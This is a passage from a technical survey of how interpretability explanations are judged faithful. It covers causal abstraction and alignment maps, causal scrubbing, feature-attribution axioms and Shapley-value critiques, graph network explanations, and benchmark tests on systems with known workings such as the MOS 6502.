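The perfect scores on random networks are clear false acceptances. A random network can't have learned to recognise the order of names, so the map must have learned to do it. This also explains how the experiments could succeed without the theorem's fifth assumption. The network only needed to preserve the information in its input, because the map could use that information to recognise the order.

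### The cost of requiring linear maps

The usual fix is to allow only linear maps. In most of these experiments, the map rotates the coordinates of a layer so that each variable has its own set of directions. A rotation can't do much computing, so a good score is more likely to reflect something about the network. But restricting the maps this way assumes that networks store information linearly, and at least some don't.

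In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to repeat a sequence of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single list of numbers, its hidden state. After the last symbol, the network must produce its answer from this state alone. The networks repeated at least 95 per cent of sequences perfectly, so the state must contain the symbols and their order.

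The simplest hypothesis is that each position in the sequence has its own directions in the hidden state. Csordás and colleagues tested this by swapping those directions between two sequences and checking whether the network then produced the right mixture of symbols. They also tested whether the network stored neighbouring symbols as pairs. For the smallest networks, both kinds of linear swap almost always failed.

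They then noticed that these networks store each new symbol more faintly than the one before. A simplified version for the sequence b, d, a is

state = 1 × b + 0.1 × d + 0.01 × a

where b, d and a are fixed directions, one for each symbol. The network first produces b, because it is the strongest. Its answer then becomes its next input, which allows it to subtract b from the state and leave d as the strongest. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

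No rotation can separate the positions, because if b occurred first and third, both copies would lie along the same direction and differ only in size. We can still change one position. In the example, adding 0.1 × (c − d) to the state replaces d with c. Csordás and colleagues learned the directions and sizes from data and measured how often the network produced the intended sequence after such a change.

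| Size of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear swap, single symbols | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear swap, pairs of symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion intervention | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

For the small networks, the linear test is a clear false rejection. It gives a score of about zero to the claim that the state stores a symbol for each position, even though the network could not do its task without storing those symbols. Csordás and colleagues also showed that the search for directions did not cause the failure, since the same method succeeded on equally small networks that didn't receive their own answers as input and so couldn't decode an onion representation by removing one layer at a time.

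However, the onion intervention also worked on the largest networks, where each position does have its own directions, so a high score isn't enough to show that a network uses an onion representation. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it worked there because of the networks' gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the state. In networks of every size, the gates start open and close as the sequence goes on, so the intervention can approximate the larger networks too. Better evidence for the onion is that the gates close slowly and all together in a small network, but sharply and one after another in a large one.

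These were small networks on a very simple task, and the onion works only for reading out a sequence in a fixed order. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no case in which a trained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly. Requiring linear maps may therefore cause few false rejections in practice, but a researcher who uses only linear maps would probably not discover any exceptions.

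### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem but don't think it refutes causal abstraction. They compare it with an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that on simple definitions almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Many philosophers responded by requiring the object to have the same causal structure as the computation. The theorem shows that even this requirement is too weak if we put no limits on the translation between object and computation.

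One view separates implementation from explanation. If an alignment map exists, we can use it to control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, and to change one variable without disturbing the others. On this view, the network therefore implements the algorithm, however strange the map is, but that fact may explain very little.

One of their examples is a circuit that compares two pairs of items and outputs "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair separately. In this circuit, one part, D1, checks whether the first pair matches, but another, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four items. No part checks the second pair alone.

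But we can define a new variable that is on when D1 and D2 agree. If the first pair matches, the final answer is "yes" exactly when the second pair matches. If the first pair doesn't match, the final answer is "yes" exactly when the second pair doesn't match. In both cases, D1 and D2 agree exactly when the second pair matches. The translation is reversible, so the circuit implements the natural algorithm under the permissive definition.

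The interventions are awkward, though. In the natural algorithm, we can set the result for the first pair to "no match" by changing one variable. In the circuit, we also have to replace D2 with a function that depends only on the second pair and returns "yes" when the items in that pair differ. Many people would deny that the circuit really uses the natural algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that we have this intuition because we usually want explanations to cover more than the behaviour we have already observed. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair separately, we expect the child to be able to do the same with arrows. An explanation in terms of variables the system uses should support such predictions, but one that depends on an elaborate translation probably won't.

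An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this. IIA was low when the sentences used to test the map contained different names from those used to train it. But the maps that scored 100 per cent on random networks had also passed a test on new sentences with familiar names. Generalisation is therefore a useful test only if the new inputs differ from the old ones in the right way, and neither paper gives a rule for choosing them.

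Neither paper gives a general rule for choosing maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when we have reason to believe that the network stores the relevant features linearly, and otherwise some trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions to vary with the system and the task. This advice is reasonable, but it means that we can't use causal abstraction to determine whether an explanation is faithful until we have judged how the system stores information.

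### Grades instead of verdicts

If the exact definition is too strict, an obvious response is to measure how far an explanation falls short. Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction by three choices:

- a measure of the difference between H's prediction and the translated state of L;
- a probability for each intervention;
- a way of summarising the differences, such as the average or the maximum.

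In their example, L adds two whole numbers, and H adds them after rounding each down to a multiple of ten. L computes 17 + 25 = 42, which rounds down to 40, but H computes 10 + 20 = 30. L's rounded sum and H's sum differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5.

The same explanation would get a different grade under other choices. Its maximum error is 10, and its IIA, the share of exact matches, would be 55 per cent. An error of 4.5 is trivial if the sums are in the millions but serious if they are usually below 20.

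For the pendulum, we could measure the distance between the two predicted positions and give most of the probability to short runs. The 32-bit explanation would then get a very good grade, but it would get a bad one if we gave most of the probability to long runs. The choice of interventions therefore has to reflect how far ahead the explanation is supposed to predict.

An approximate explanation can also be preferable even when an exact one is available. Imagine a network that compares two pairs correctly except for one combination of items, which it wrongly treats as a match. An exact abstraction must include this exception. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that a simpler algorithm that leaves it out may explain more, because it lets us describe the exception as a mistake. The exact definition rejects the simpler algorithm, although most people would probably accept it as the explanation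 of what the network does.

Grades for explanations can be hard to interpret. Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to test explanations of how a small language model continues repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" has just appeared again, the model predicts "B". In a simple and widely known explanation, one component records which word came before each word, and another uses this record to find what followed "A" last time. This explanation recovered only 35 per cent of the model's performance, where 100 per cent is its normal performance and 0 is its performance with the labels shuffled. After Redwood Research revised the explanation, partly by letting the second component compare three consecutive words instead of one, it recovered 86 per cent.

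The test may have wrongly rejected a good explanation, or it may have shown that the explanation was incomplete. Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, takes the second view, but admitted in a comment on the original post to not really knowing what the percentages meant. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, worried that the test was too strict.

The scores of different explanations are also hard to compare. Redwood Research tested three claims about how a small network checks whether brackets are balanced. The first and second claims together recovered 88 per cent of performance, and the first and third recovered 84 per cent, but all three recovered only 72 per cent. Causal scrubbing makes more changes with each added claim, and these changes can reduce performance. The do-nothing explanation, which makes no claims about what can safely change, therefore scores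 100 per cent.

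## Axioms and proofs about feature attribution

Feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to one prediction, usually relative to a baseline input. Unlike causal abstraction, which concerns what happens inside a model, it deals only with how the model's inputs relate to its output.

Nobody can look up the right attribution scores for a trained network, so some researchers have tried to derive them from axioms, which are general properties that any good method should have. Others have proved that methods satisfying the axioms can still mislead people.

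### What the axioms require

The simplest attribution method is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when we change a feature slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives a one-feature example in which it seems to fail:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so f rises in step with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output goes from 0 to 1. Since x is the only feature, the whole change must be due to x. But f is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero.

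Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1.

The paper's main axioms, besides attribution completeness, are:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Gradients violate this axiom.
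- **Dummy.** If the output never depends on a feature, the feature gets a score of zero.
- **Linearity.** If a network is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.
- **Implementation invariance.** If two networks give the same output for every input, they get the same scores, however they work inside.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they get equal scores.

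Integrated gradients is the only method following a single path from baseline to input that satisfies all of these. Some methods that average over several paths also satisfy them, including Shapley values, which come from game theory. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give very different scores. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is smaller all along the straight path from baseline to input. The Shapley value of each feature is ½, because raising either one alone from the baseline leaves the output at 0. The paper calls the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

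Implementation invariance is a problem for anyone who wants to explain a mechanism, because it requires the same scores whenever the pattern of inputs and outputs is the same. Suzy's and Billy's rocks have the same pattern as the two simultaneous shots, so the scores must be the same in both cases, and symmetry requires Suzy's score to equal Billy's. But the accepted explanation of the broken bottle gives Suzy all the credit, so it violates the axioms.

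A defender of the axioms can reply that attribution should explain the function a network computes, not how the network computes it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) takes this view and warns that scores might otherwise carry information about a network's architecture. Choosing to explain only the function is reasonable, but then the axioms can't be conditions on faithful explanation in general.

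### Shifting the input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed a further axiom, input invariance. If a transformation of the input doesn't affect the model, it shouldn't affect the attribution.

To test this, they trained a network to read handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network that compensates for the shift. If a neuron in the first layer has weights w and bias b, and we add m to the input, changing the bias to b − w·m cancels the shift:

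w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The two networks have the same weights and gradients and give the same output for every image. But integrated gradients with a baseline of all zeros gave different scores for the two networks.

For example, suppose the first network outputs the value of a single pixel. A white pixel has the value 1, so its score against a baseline of 0 is 1. For the second network, the white pixel has the value 0, but the output is still 1. The input equals the baseline, so the score is 0.

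Using a black image as the baseline solved the problem for this shift, because black moves from 0 to −1 along with the other pixel values. It failed when Kindermans and colleagues instead added a checkerboard pattern to the images. The pattern appeared in the attributions, even though it did not affect the network's output.

*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) objects that this comparison is unfair because the black baseline moves with the input while the zero baseline stays fixed. If we shift the zero baseline too, the explanation doesn't change, even if the shift is uneven. The mathematics supports this, since integrated gradients depends only on the difference between input and baseline and on the slopes between them, and shifting both together changes neither.

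In the experiment, a baseline of zero means a black image for the first network and a white one for the second. The first network's scores therefore explain how its output differs from its output for a black image, while the second network's scores use a white image for comparison. Both sets of scores can be correct, so treating the difference between them as an error is a false rejection. The test is still useful for catching the practical mistake of using a zero baseline without checking what it represents.

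The reply doesn't settle which baseline to use. Against a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, however much the network relies on it, because the pixel doesn't differ from the baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several remedies, such as averaging over many baselines or giving more weight to suitable ones. These make the scores depend less on any single baseline, but someone still has to choose the set or the weights.

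### Shapley values and sufficient sets

In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the players. The value v(S) of a set of features S is usually the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest vary. We add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and a feature's Shapley value is the average change in v when we add it. SHAP, a widely used tool, estimates these values. Other definitions of v give different Shapley values. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes one that sets the features outside S to a baseline.

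Another way to explain a prediction is to name features that guarantee it. A set of features is sufficient in this strict sense if changing the other features cannot change the prediction, and minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. This definition handles overdetermination well. In the OR system with A and B both on, the minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {B}, so both units are relevant.

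One of their examples is a classifier with three on-off features. It outputs x₁ when x₃ is off and x₂ when x₃ is on. Suppose all three are on, so the output is 1. There are two minimal sufficient sets:

- {x₂, x₃}, because x₃ selects x₂, which is on;
- {x₁, x₂}, because the output is 1 whichever of them x₃ selects.

All three features are therefore relevant. To calculate the Shapley values, we need the average output for each set of fixed features:

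| Fixed features | None | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁, x₂ | x₁, x₃ | x₂, x₃ | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | ½ | ¾ | ¾ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 |

Adding x₃ first or last doesn't change the average. Adding it after x₁ alone lowers the average from ¾ to ½, and adding it after x₂ alone raises it from ¾ to 1. These effects cancel, so x₃ has a Shapley value of 0, while x₁ has 0.125 and x₂ has 0.375.

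Anyone who knew the design would mention x₃, since it determines which feature the classifier copies. Switching x₃ off would not change this output, but that does not justify its score of zero, because the same is true of x₁, which gets a positive score.

An example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, is harder to defend. A small decision tree outputs 1 whenever x₁ is on. If x₁ is off, the output is 3/2 when x₂ is on and −½ when x₂ is off. With both features on, the output is 1 because x₁ is on, and x₂ is irrelevant. But the Shapley value of x₁ is 0 and that of x₂ is ¼:

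- The average output is ¾ with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed and 5/4 with x₂ fixed.
- Adding x₁ first raises the average by ¼, and adding it second lowers it by ¼.
- Adding x₂ first raises the average by ½, and adding it second does nothing.

The axioms allow these scores, even though the scores get this prediction backwards. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that never affects the output, but x₂ does affect it when x₁ is off. The axiom also doesn't imply that a feature with a score of zero has no influence.

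Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with similar disagreements exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features. Their lower bounds on the number of these functions are loose, however, and don't show how often trained models behave this way.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes these results to the usual definition of v and keeps the Shapley formula. In the version that *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses, v depends only on whether a set of features is sufficient for the prediction. If v is 1 for sufficient sets and 0 for others, x₁ gets a score of 1 in the decision tree and x₂ gets 0. In the three-feature classifier, x₁ and x₃ get ⅙ each and x₂ gets ⅔.

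The repair fixes both examples but has drawbacks. The new scores always sum to 1, so they no longer satisfy attribution completeness for the model's output. Checking whether a set is sufficient can take a lot of computation. Sufficiency is also all-or-nothing, so a set of features that fixes the prediction for all but one in a million inputs has the same value as the empty set. Létoffé and colleagues let the output vary within a chosen margin, which helps with small deviations but not with rare large ones.

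### Predicting the effect of a change

Attribution completeness guarantees consistency. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call a method consistent if inputs with the same explanation always get the same prediction. SHAP is perfectly consistent because its scores and a fixed constant add up to the output. Gradients are not, since the function f(x) = x has a gradient of 1 everywhere but a different output for every input.

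But people often use attributions to predict what would happen if the input changed. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether its X-ray classifier would respond to a change in a watermark. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can be no better than guessing for such predictions.

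The idea behind the proof needs only one feature. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare two models:

- Model 1 outputs x.
- Model 2 outputs 3x until x = ½, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls by one unit for each unit of x.

Model 1 and Model 2 both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so attribution completeness gives the feature x a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in x raises the output of Model 1 and lowers that of Model 2, so we can't predict the direction of the change from the score alone.

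The general theorem has these conditions:

1. The method satisfies attribution completeness, and it is linear in the sense that, if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
2. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood we are asking about.
3. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either kind of behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

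The theorem limits how well the scores can distinguish rising models from falling ones. The lowest probability of recognising any rising model and the lowest probability of recognising any falling one add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply if we know, for example, that the model is linear. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average. For simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a random coefficient a, the sign of a complete and linear attribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time under their assumptions. They then trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method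 did much better than chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and observing the output directly.

They also prove that the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to small enough changes. In the saturation example, a slight change in x at x = 2 makes no difference to the output, so the gradient of zero is correct. The score of 1 from integrated gradients is also correct, because it explains the difference from the baseline. The sensitivity axiom rejects the gradient only because the axiom assumes that we want to explain that difference.

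Requiring an explanation to stay the same across models can also cause false rejections. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of closely correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it ranks every pair. Many models may fit the same data equally well. If two features carry nearly the same information, one model may rely more on the first and another more on the second. Faithful rankings for the two models must then differ, so they can't be stable. Someone who demands stability will therefore reject a correct ranking of one model's features because another model uses those features differently.

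### A criterion that only the whole graph can pass

Graph neural networks make predictions about things like molecules, which we can represent as nodes connected by edges. In each layer, every node combines its own information with messages from its neighbours. An explanation is usually part of the graph, such as a group of atoms.

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (2025), Azzolin, Longa and colleagues call a subgraph explanation strictly faithful if no change to the rest of the graph affects the output and every change to the explanation does. They then consider injective networks, which never turn two different sets of messages into the same internal value. This lets them distinguish more graphs, but it also means that every part of the graph that can reach the output affects it.

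The only strictly faithful explanation of a prediction about a whole graph is therefore the whole graph. If the prediction is about one node, and the network has L layers that pass messages only between neighbours, the only strictly faithful explanation is everything within L steps of that node. The proof covers changes that remove or alter parts of the graph but don't add new ones.

These explanations don't depend on what the network has learned, so two networks with the same architecture but opposite tasks would get the same explanation. Suppose a network predicts that a molecule is toxic almost entirely because of one group of atoms, and that deleting a distant bond lowers the predicted probability from 0.9700 to 0.9699. Naming the group would be a useful explanation, but strict faithfulness rejects it, along with every other explanation smaller than the whole molecule.

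Azzolin and colleagues note that we can instead accept explanations that are faithful enough and smaller than the whole graph. But graded measures of faithfulness can rank explanations differently depending on how the rest of the graph is altered. When Azzolin and colleagues compared explanations from two networks, LECI and GSAT, LECI scored higher with one method of alteration, 81 to 78, and GSAT scored higher with the other, 84 to 82.

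Some graded measures also fail to penalise padding. One popular test deletes the entire explanation and measures the effect. In a one-layer network, only a node's immediate neighbours matter, so deleting the edges to those neighbours has the same effect whether or not a hundred irrelevant edges are deleted too. Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation, so that a padded explanation is more likely to lose only irrelevant ones. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30 per cent of edges to the top 90 per cent, an existing measure rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while theirs fell from 54 to 34.

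Another solution is to change the network. In a modular design, one part selects a piece of the graph and another predicts from that piece, much like the hard-selection models for text. Small explanations can then be strictly faithful. But popular designs let information leak from the rest of the graph, for example by giving unselected edges a low weight instead of zero. Even without leaks, a change elsewhere in the graph may cause the first part to select a different piece.

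### Three criteria and three winners

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about which of two explanations is better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that both can also disagree with infidelity, which tests whether the attributions predict how the score changes when we alter the input. If I is the amount we subtract from the input x, s is the model's score and φ is the list of attributions, then

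infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Lower scores are better. Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria "rank-non-equivalent" if they rank at least one pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

Their proof is a single example with four features, all on. We remove a feature by turning it off. The score depends on which features are on:

| Features on | Score | Features on | Score |
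|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 | 2, 3 | 7 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 | 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 | 1, 4 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 | | |

Turning off features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity here is the average squared error in predicting these four drops. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, we use the set of each attribution's two highest-ranked features.

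| Explanation | Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| E2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| E3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

For example, E2's errors are 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 25.5. With only its top two features, the score is 7, so its sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. Without them, the score is 5, so its comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15.

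E1 ranks first on infidelity, E2 on sufficiency, and E3 on comprehensiveness. For any two of these explanations, each therefore ranks above the other on the criterion where it comes first.

E1 gives the exact effect of removing any single feature, but it ranks last on the other two criteria because they test different claims. One is that features 1 and 2 together are enough for the score, and the other is that the score depends on them as a pair. People who offer E1 as a list of single-feature effects are not making either claim.

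Shanklin and colleagues describe such differences with a general formula:

faithfulness = 𝒜 [ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

It has three parts. The distribution ν determines the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs to test. The function ℓ assesses the model's response to each comparison ω, and 𝒜 aggregates the assessments into one number, with higher numbers better. They put eight existing criteria into this form, including these five:

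| Criterion | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Alter the input at random in a chosen way | Squared error in the predicted change, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features with baseline values | Drop in score, paired with the set's total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named features | Drop in score | Mean |
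| Sufficiency | Keep only the named features | New score minus old score | Mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Alter features outside the top-ranked set | Size of the change, with a minus sign | Mean |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency make only one comparison, so taking the mean does nothing.

The formula covers criteria that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, but not tests that retrain the model or intervene on its internal values. Like implementation invariance, it therefore can't distinguish two networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms.

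The four-feature example supports Shanklin and colleagues' view that such criteria test different claims. Every score in it is exact, so more precise measurement wouldn't remove the disagreement.

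## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Most of the examples so far have only a few parts, so anyone can work out the right explanation by hand. To test criteria on something more complicated, researchers need a complicated system they already understand, and engineers have built many of these.

### A microprocessor with a known design

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and analysed the recordings with standard methods from neuroscience.

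Computer science students learn how a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the processor switches on its arithmetic unit. This unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates with a few transistors each.

The methods from neuroscience found patterns in the recordings but did not recover this organisation:

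- **Removing transistors.** Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on whether the games started, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Some removals stopped only one game, which might suggest that there is a "Donkey Kong transistor". But these transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders.
- **Tuning curves.** Some transistors switched on much more often at particular levels of screen brightness. Jonas and Kording looked at five of them and knew from the design that none was directly related to brightness.
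- **Granger causality.** This method asks whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the activity of another. It correctly found that the registers (small stores of data) affect the accumulator, which holds results. It missed the influence in the other direction during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.
- **Dimensionality reduction.** Summarising the activity as six patterns revealed the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information.

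These methods are meant for finding explanations rather than judging them, but the removal experiment also works as a test of plain minimality. The textbook account of the chip would fail that test because it covers every transistor, including the 1,565 (about 45 per cent) that the games can start without. The rejection would be false, because the textbook account explains how the chip runs any program and the experiment tested too few. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from removals if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation.

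They recommend testing methods on engineered systems before applying them to brains. Most of the differences they list between a brain and a processor, such as the chip's single type of transistor and its lack of randomness, should make the chip easier to analyse.

### Ten systems and their faulty versions

The 6502 is also one of the ten systems on which Méloux and colleagues tested criteria in 2026. The table lists the systems, their accepted explanations and one fault for each.

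| Detailed system | Accepted explanation | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gas of interacting particles | Ideal gas law or van der Waals equation | Wrong power of temperature in the law |
| Individual predators and prey | Lotka-Volterra equations for the two populations | Prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast in the equations |
| Particles drifting at random along a line | Heat equation in one dimension | No diffusion in the equation |
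| Vibrating 16 × 16 lattice | Heat equation in two dimensions | Diffusion ten times too fast in the equation |
| Simulated magnetic material | Ising model, a grid of spins that influence their neighbours | Influence twice as strong in the model |
| Transformer compiled from a program | The program, which ranks numbers by size | Ranks in reverse order |
| Network of genes in six cells | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | Map points to cells that aren't neighbours |
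| Wires of a two-bit adder | Arithmetic on two-bit numbers | OR in place of XOR |
| Voltages in a transistor circuit | Two logic gates, XOR and AND | OR in place of XOR |
| Transistors of the 6502 | Its logic gates, or its instructions | One bit of the accumulator stuck at 0 |

The measures came from four families. Observational measures compare the outputs of the system and the explanation. Functional measures compare how the outputs respond to the inputs. Information-theoretic measures compare the information each model retains, and causal measures compare what happens after an intervention.

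Many of the measures apply only to some systems. For example, those that compare whole sequences of states need a system that changes over time. Of the measures that applied widely, the causal abstraction measures were best at separating sound explanations from faulty ones.

#### Why some measures rejected sound explanations

Sound explanations received high errors from information-bottleneck scores, Sobol indices and two measures of how an explanation responds to changes in its own parameters. Méloux and colleagues blame sensitivity to the input distribution in every case, but their descriptions of the measures suggest more specific reasons.

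An information-bottleneck score rewards an explanation for retaining information about the output and penalises it for retaining information about the input. Let X be the input, Y the system's output, and T what the explanation retains. H is the amount of information in a variable, I is the amount that two variables share, and β sets the weight of the reward. On a scale from 0 to 1,

error = [I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) + β H(Y)] / [H(X) + β H(Y)]

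Suppose a system computes the XOR of two random bits, and T is the explanation's prediction, which is always correct. Then H(X) is 2 bits and the other three quantities are 1 bit each, so the error is 1/(2 + β). With β = 1, this perfect explanation has an error of ⅓, above the pass mark of 0.10. It passes only if β is at least 8, because the penalty applies even to information required for the prediction.

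The causal sensitivity index measures how much an explanation's causal error changes when each of its parameters is set to zero. A sound explanation starts with almost no error, so if all its parameters matter, the change is large. If the index is used as a measure of error, an explanation therefore scores worse for having no unnecessary parameters, which is what minimality requires. The index may still be useful for finding which parameters matter.

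The false rejections by Sobol indices may be partly due to sampling error. In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues explain that they calculated the indices from too few samples on several systems, and they warn against concluding that the measure is inherently uninformative.

Méloux and colleagues prevented two other false rejections by adjusting the tests. One functional measure, infidelity, changes each input slightly and compares the responses. On the 6502, adding 1 to an instruction's code turns it into a different instruction, which made correct explanations appear to disagree with the chip, so they changed only the registers. They also ignored two bits of the chip's status register that store no lasting information, because otherwise every instruction that affects the register would have seemed to fail. Both adjustments required knowing how the chip works, and a researcher studying an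 unfamiliar system might not realise they were necessary.

#### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues propose a measure of their own, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). With H as the explanation, L as the detailed system and τ as the alignment map, it works as follows:

1. Choose some variables of H at random and give them random values.
2. Choose a state of the corresponding parts of L that τ translates into those values.
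3. Run both models with these settings, translate L's result and measure how far it is from H's.
4. Repeat this many times and average the differences.

Unlike interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the CAE compares internal variables as well as outputs, and it can use values that never arise in ordinary runs. About 30 interventions were enough to detect most faults.

For a gas at low density, the CAE accepts both gas laws in each of three versions, which treat a different quantity as the effect:

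| Quantity treated as the effect | Error of the ideal gas law | Error of the van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.0231 | 0.0135 |
| Volume | 0.0397 | 0.0520 |
| Temperature | 0.0278 | 0.0435 |

All six errors are well below 0.10, so there are no false rejections here. Méloux and colleagues describe the van der Waals equation as slightly more faithful in most conditions, but in this table it does better only when pressure is the effect. Each figure comes from ten samples, so small differences may not be meaningful.

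Accepting all three directions does not repeat the flagpole problem, even though we don't normally explain a gas's temperature by its pressure. For the third version, Méloux and colleagues added a controller that adjusts the temperature to suit the pressure and volume, so pressure and volume determine temperature in that simulation.

The errors also rise where physicists would expect. As density increased from 0.05 to 0.85 in the simulation's units, the error of the ideal gas law rose steadily. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size and attraction of molecules, stayed accurate up to higher densities. Above 0.45, both errors were close to 1.

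#### Noise in the parts left out

The full version of the CAE also injects noise into parts of L that the explanation leaves out, so it could easily reject a sound explanation. For example, the accepted explanation of the transistor circuit doesn't mention the wires between its gates, but noise on those wires can change the output.

To avoid this, Méloux and colleagues label such wires "internal" and inject noise only into parts that should have no effect according to the explanation. The distinction is reasonable, but someone has to make it for each system. It also leaves little to test, because most of the ten systems have no parts that would receive noise. One appendix lists the two-bit adder and the gene network as the exceptions, but according to another, the adder has no such parts either.

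Most of the evidence for the noise test therefore comes from six small experiments. Each compares a sound explanation with an unsound one that matches the system except under certain interventions. The last three columns of the table show whether each measure detected the fault.

| Experiment | What the system does | What the unsound explanation claims | IIA | CAE without noise test | CAE with noise test |
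|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden cause | A resource r multiplies the final number of prey by 1 + γr | Only the starting populations matter | No | No | Yes |
| 2. Backup path | y = m OR (a XOR b) | y = m | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Wrong intermediate | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. False intermediate cause | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
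| 5. Unreachable states | y is on when m is 2 or 3 | y is on when m is 1, 2 or 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Missing causal link | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | No | Yes | Yes |

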